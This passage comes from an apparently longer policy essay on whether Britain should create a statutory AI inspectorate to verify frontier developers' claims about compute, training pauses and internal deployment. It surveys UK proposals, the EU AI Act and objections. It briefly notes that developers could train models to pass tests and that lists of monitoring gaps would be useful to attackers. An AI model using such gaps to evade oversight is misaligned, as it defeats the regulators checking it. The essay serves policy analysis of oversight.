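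Under the code, officials should normally give at least 48 hours' notice, seek the occupier's consent, come at a reasonable hour and bring no more people than they need. They can visit without notice if giving it would defeat the purpose of the visit. A court can take a breach of the code into account, though the breach is not an offence in itself. An AI inspector could therefore still make surprise visits, but would need to record the reason for each one. The new Act could sensibly name some acceptable reasons, such as the risk that someone would change a monitor's settings before the inspector arrived.

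### What politicians and campaigners have proposed

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. The government never introduced a bill to do this, and compulsory testing would in any case have covered the developers' models, not their records. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

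By spring 2026 ministers were defending a different approach, in which regulators would deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described it in a written answer in April, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's tests had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary system. The minister replied that the law already covered many of those cases and that policy discussions were continuing (Westminster Brief).

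The most detailed proposal for inspections is in the campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law that would ban the development of AI systems able to overpower or evade the armed forces, police and government. Section 25 provides for "challenge inspections", in which an inspector authorised by the Home Secretary could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations, and operate and test any AI system there. The draft does not require a warrant or advance notice. The inspector could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next test.

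The draft allows both routine inspections and inspections on suspicion of certain offences. The routine power clearly covers designated suppliers of compute, who would have to report their total capacity and keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one received and, if known, what it was for. This would be a good start on the compute accounts that Britain lacks, but the register would not show the compute a developer uses in its own data centre.

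It is less clear that developers would face routine inspections. The draft allows them for anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but section 13 requires developers to take precautions against dangerous capabilities and does not describe any of these precautions as monitoring. A developer could therefore argue that it is not subject to routine inspections.

Other parts of the draft have gaps that matter for verification. The offence of giving false information covers only sections 12 and 13, so a prosecutor might have to argue that a developer who lied during an inspection had obstructed the inspector. British statutes normally restrict the use of compelled explanations against the person who gives them, but the draft does not. It also does not expressly let inspectors demand records held abroad. Because refusing an inspector would be a crime, an American parent company could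 rely on the KBR ruling to resist such a demand.

The inspection powers also come with a ban on automated AI research, and the maximum sentence for breaking it would be life imprisonment. Parliament could adopt the powers without the ban, but would then have to write a different duty for inspectors to enforce. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that a private member's bill with the same name as ControlAI's draft has been introduced in Parliament. Such bills rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a ban of this kind, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

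On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm, and that developers can too easily pass it to the organisations that use their systems. The regulator would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence when they design, develop or deploy AI. An inspector could check records of that work, much as ONR checks a safety case. The committee also discusses prior approval for high-risk activities, which would give developers the same incentive as nuclear operators to produce evidence.

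*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, deals more directly with frontier developers. It lists separate gaps in statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the proposed regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a model's deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

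How much evaluators could check would depend on how a bill defined "meaningful access". A right to question staff and see access logs would let them check most claims about internal deployment, while a login to the model would let them do little more than AISI does already. The regulator would also need a power to inspect alongside the power to pause training, since otherwise it would have to take the developer's word that training had stopped.

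Andy Burnham's four principles of 30 November are less specific. They call for human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The Downing Street announcement does not propose giving those experts the power to enter premises or demand records. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he wants other countries to agree to the principles in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. An international agreement may take much longer than a British Act, because in September President Trump dismissed the idea that AI needs guardrails other than a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV.

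### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union already requires some of the declarations that Britain lacks. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It must also notify the European Commission when a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or when it knows the model will.

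Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

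Neither article lets Commission officials enter a developer's offices or compel an engineer to answer questions. The Commission has been able to inspect business premises in competition cases for decades, so lawmakers had a precedent available. The Commission does have wider powers, including on-site inspections, to check that some products a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, comply with the Act.

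The AI Act is also weak on internal deployment, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that the developer never releases may therefore be outside the Act, even if thousands of staff and AI agents use it. The Act does not require a company to report that it has paused a training run. A British law based on the EU's would cover claims about compute fairly well and the others poorly.

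Britain could usefully copy the EU's rule on foreign companies. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps a copy of the technical documentation and gives it to the authorities on request. If a British representative had a duty to hold access logs and scheduler records, an inspector could examine them in Britain even if the developer had no other staff there.

### Objections to an AI inspectorate

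Developers could reasonably worry that inspectors would make their models easier to steal, because each official with access to a company's systems is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. But most of the useful checks need only logs, hashes and tests on the developer's own machines, so the law could forbid inspectors to remove model weights from the premises. ControlAI's draft has no such restriction and lets an inspector copy any data found there. The regulator's notes would still be sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of the routes that a company's monitoring misses. The British government's computers are not always secure. A cyber attack in November 2026 forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Inspectors would do better to keep such notes on the company's premises or on machines with no network connection.

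Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an inspector cannot forget a training method after seeing it. Many inspectors would also later work for AI companies. The regulator could require a gap before they joined a competitor, though this would make the job less attractive. Criminal penalties for disclosure are common in British inspection law and would help. But if the rules against disclosure are too strict, Parliament and the public will not learn whether a company's claim was true. The law should therefore let the regulator publish a short conclusion without the company's consent. For example, the regulator could state that it had confirmed a claimed pause, found the claim to be false or been unable to tell.

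A developer could avoid British inspectors by moving its researchers abroad. This is a serious objection to a law that applies only to premises in Britain, since it would burden companies that employ people in London and spare those that only sell subscriptions there. ControlAI's draft has this weakness, because activities carried out wholly abroad would not be offences. The duty to make declarations should instead apply to any large developer that does business in Britain, wherever it trains its models. A company would then gain much less by closing its London office. Some might still leave if inspections were frequent or disruptive, which is a reason to begin with a few well-defined records.

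Finding enough qualified inspectors would be difficult. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. Her organisation's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a cut of 35 per cent (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). The regulators who gave evidence preferred better coordination to a single new body.

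An inspectorate for frontier AI could be small. Suppose it had three inspectors for each of six developers, plus twelve specialists. Even at £150,000 a person, including overheads, those 30 people would cost £4.5 million a year, about 7 per cent of AISI's funding. The October Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Finding people with the right skills would be harder than finding the money, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. The new regulator might hire those staff away from AISI.

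An inspectorate could also harm AISI's relations with the developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A company that now volunteers information about a weakness might stop if it thought doing so would lead to a penalty. The Commons committee's answer is to keep the regulator separate from AISI. Britain already separates the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which finds out why aircraft crash, from the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines. A similar arrangement for AI would need rules limiting what AISI could pass to the regulator, with an exception for serious and immediate danger.

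The developers may also be less hostile to regulation than this objection assumes. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules that include independent assessments. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei proposed legislation providing for auditing and independent evaluators in a November essay. But TechRadar notes that expensive rules can strengthen companies rich enough to comply with them. Supporting regulation in principle is also easier than accepting an inspector who can read internal messages.

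Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July 2026, in evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026), which later wrote *Guardrails for growth*. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had a statutory right to test models before release. He added that Britain was nevertheless the only one that could test the leading closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage. He credited AISI's expertise for this access and asked why the government should switch to a different method, though he did not rule out legislation.

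The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard was not persuaded. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that the evaluations were inadequate, but called Britain's access "very tenuous". The White House interrupted that access in September.

His argument is strongest for models held abroad, because a developer might refuse a legal demand for a model it would have provided on a friendly request. It is much weaker as an objection to inspecting records. AISI could go on testing models by agreement while a separate regulator checked what developers said about their own conduct. Narayan told the committee that the outcome mattered more than the method, but the voluntary system has not yet given British officials a way to check whether a developer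 has paused a training run.
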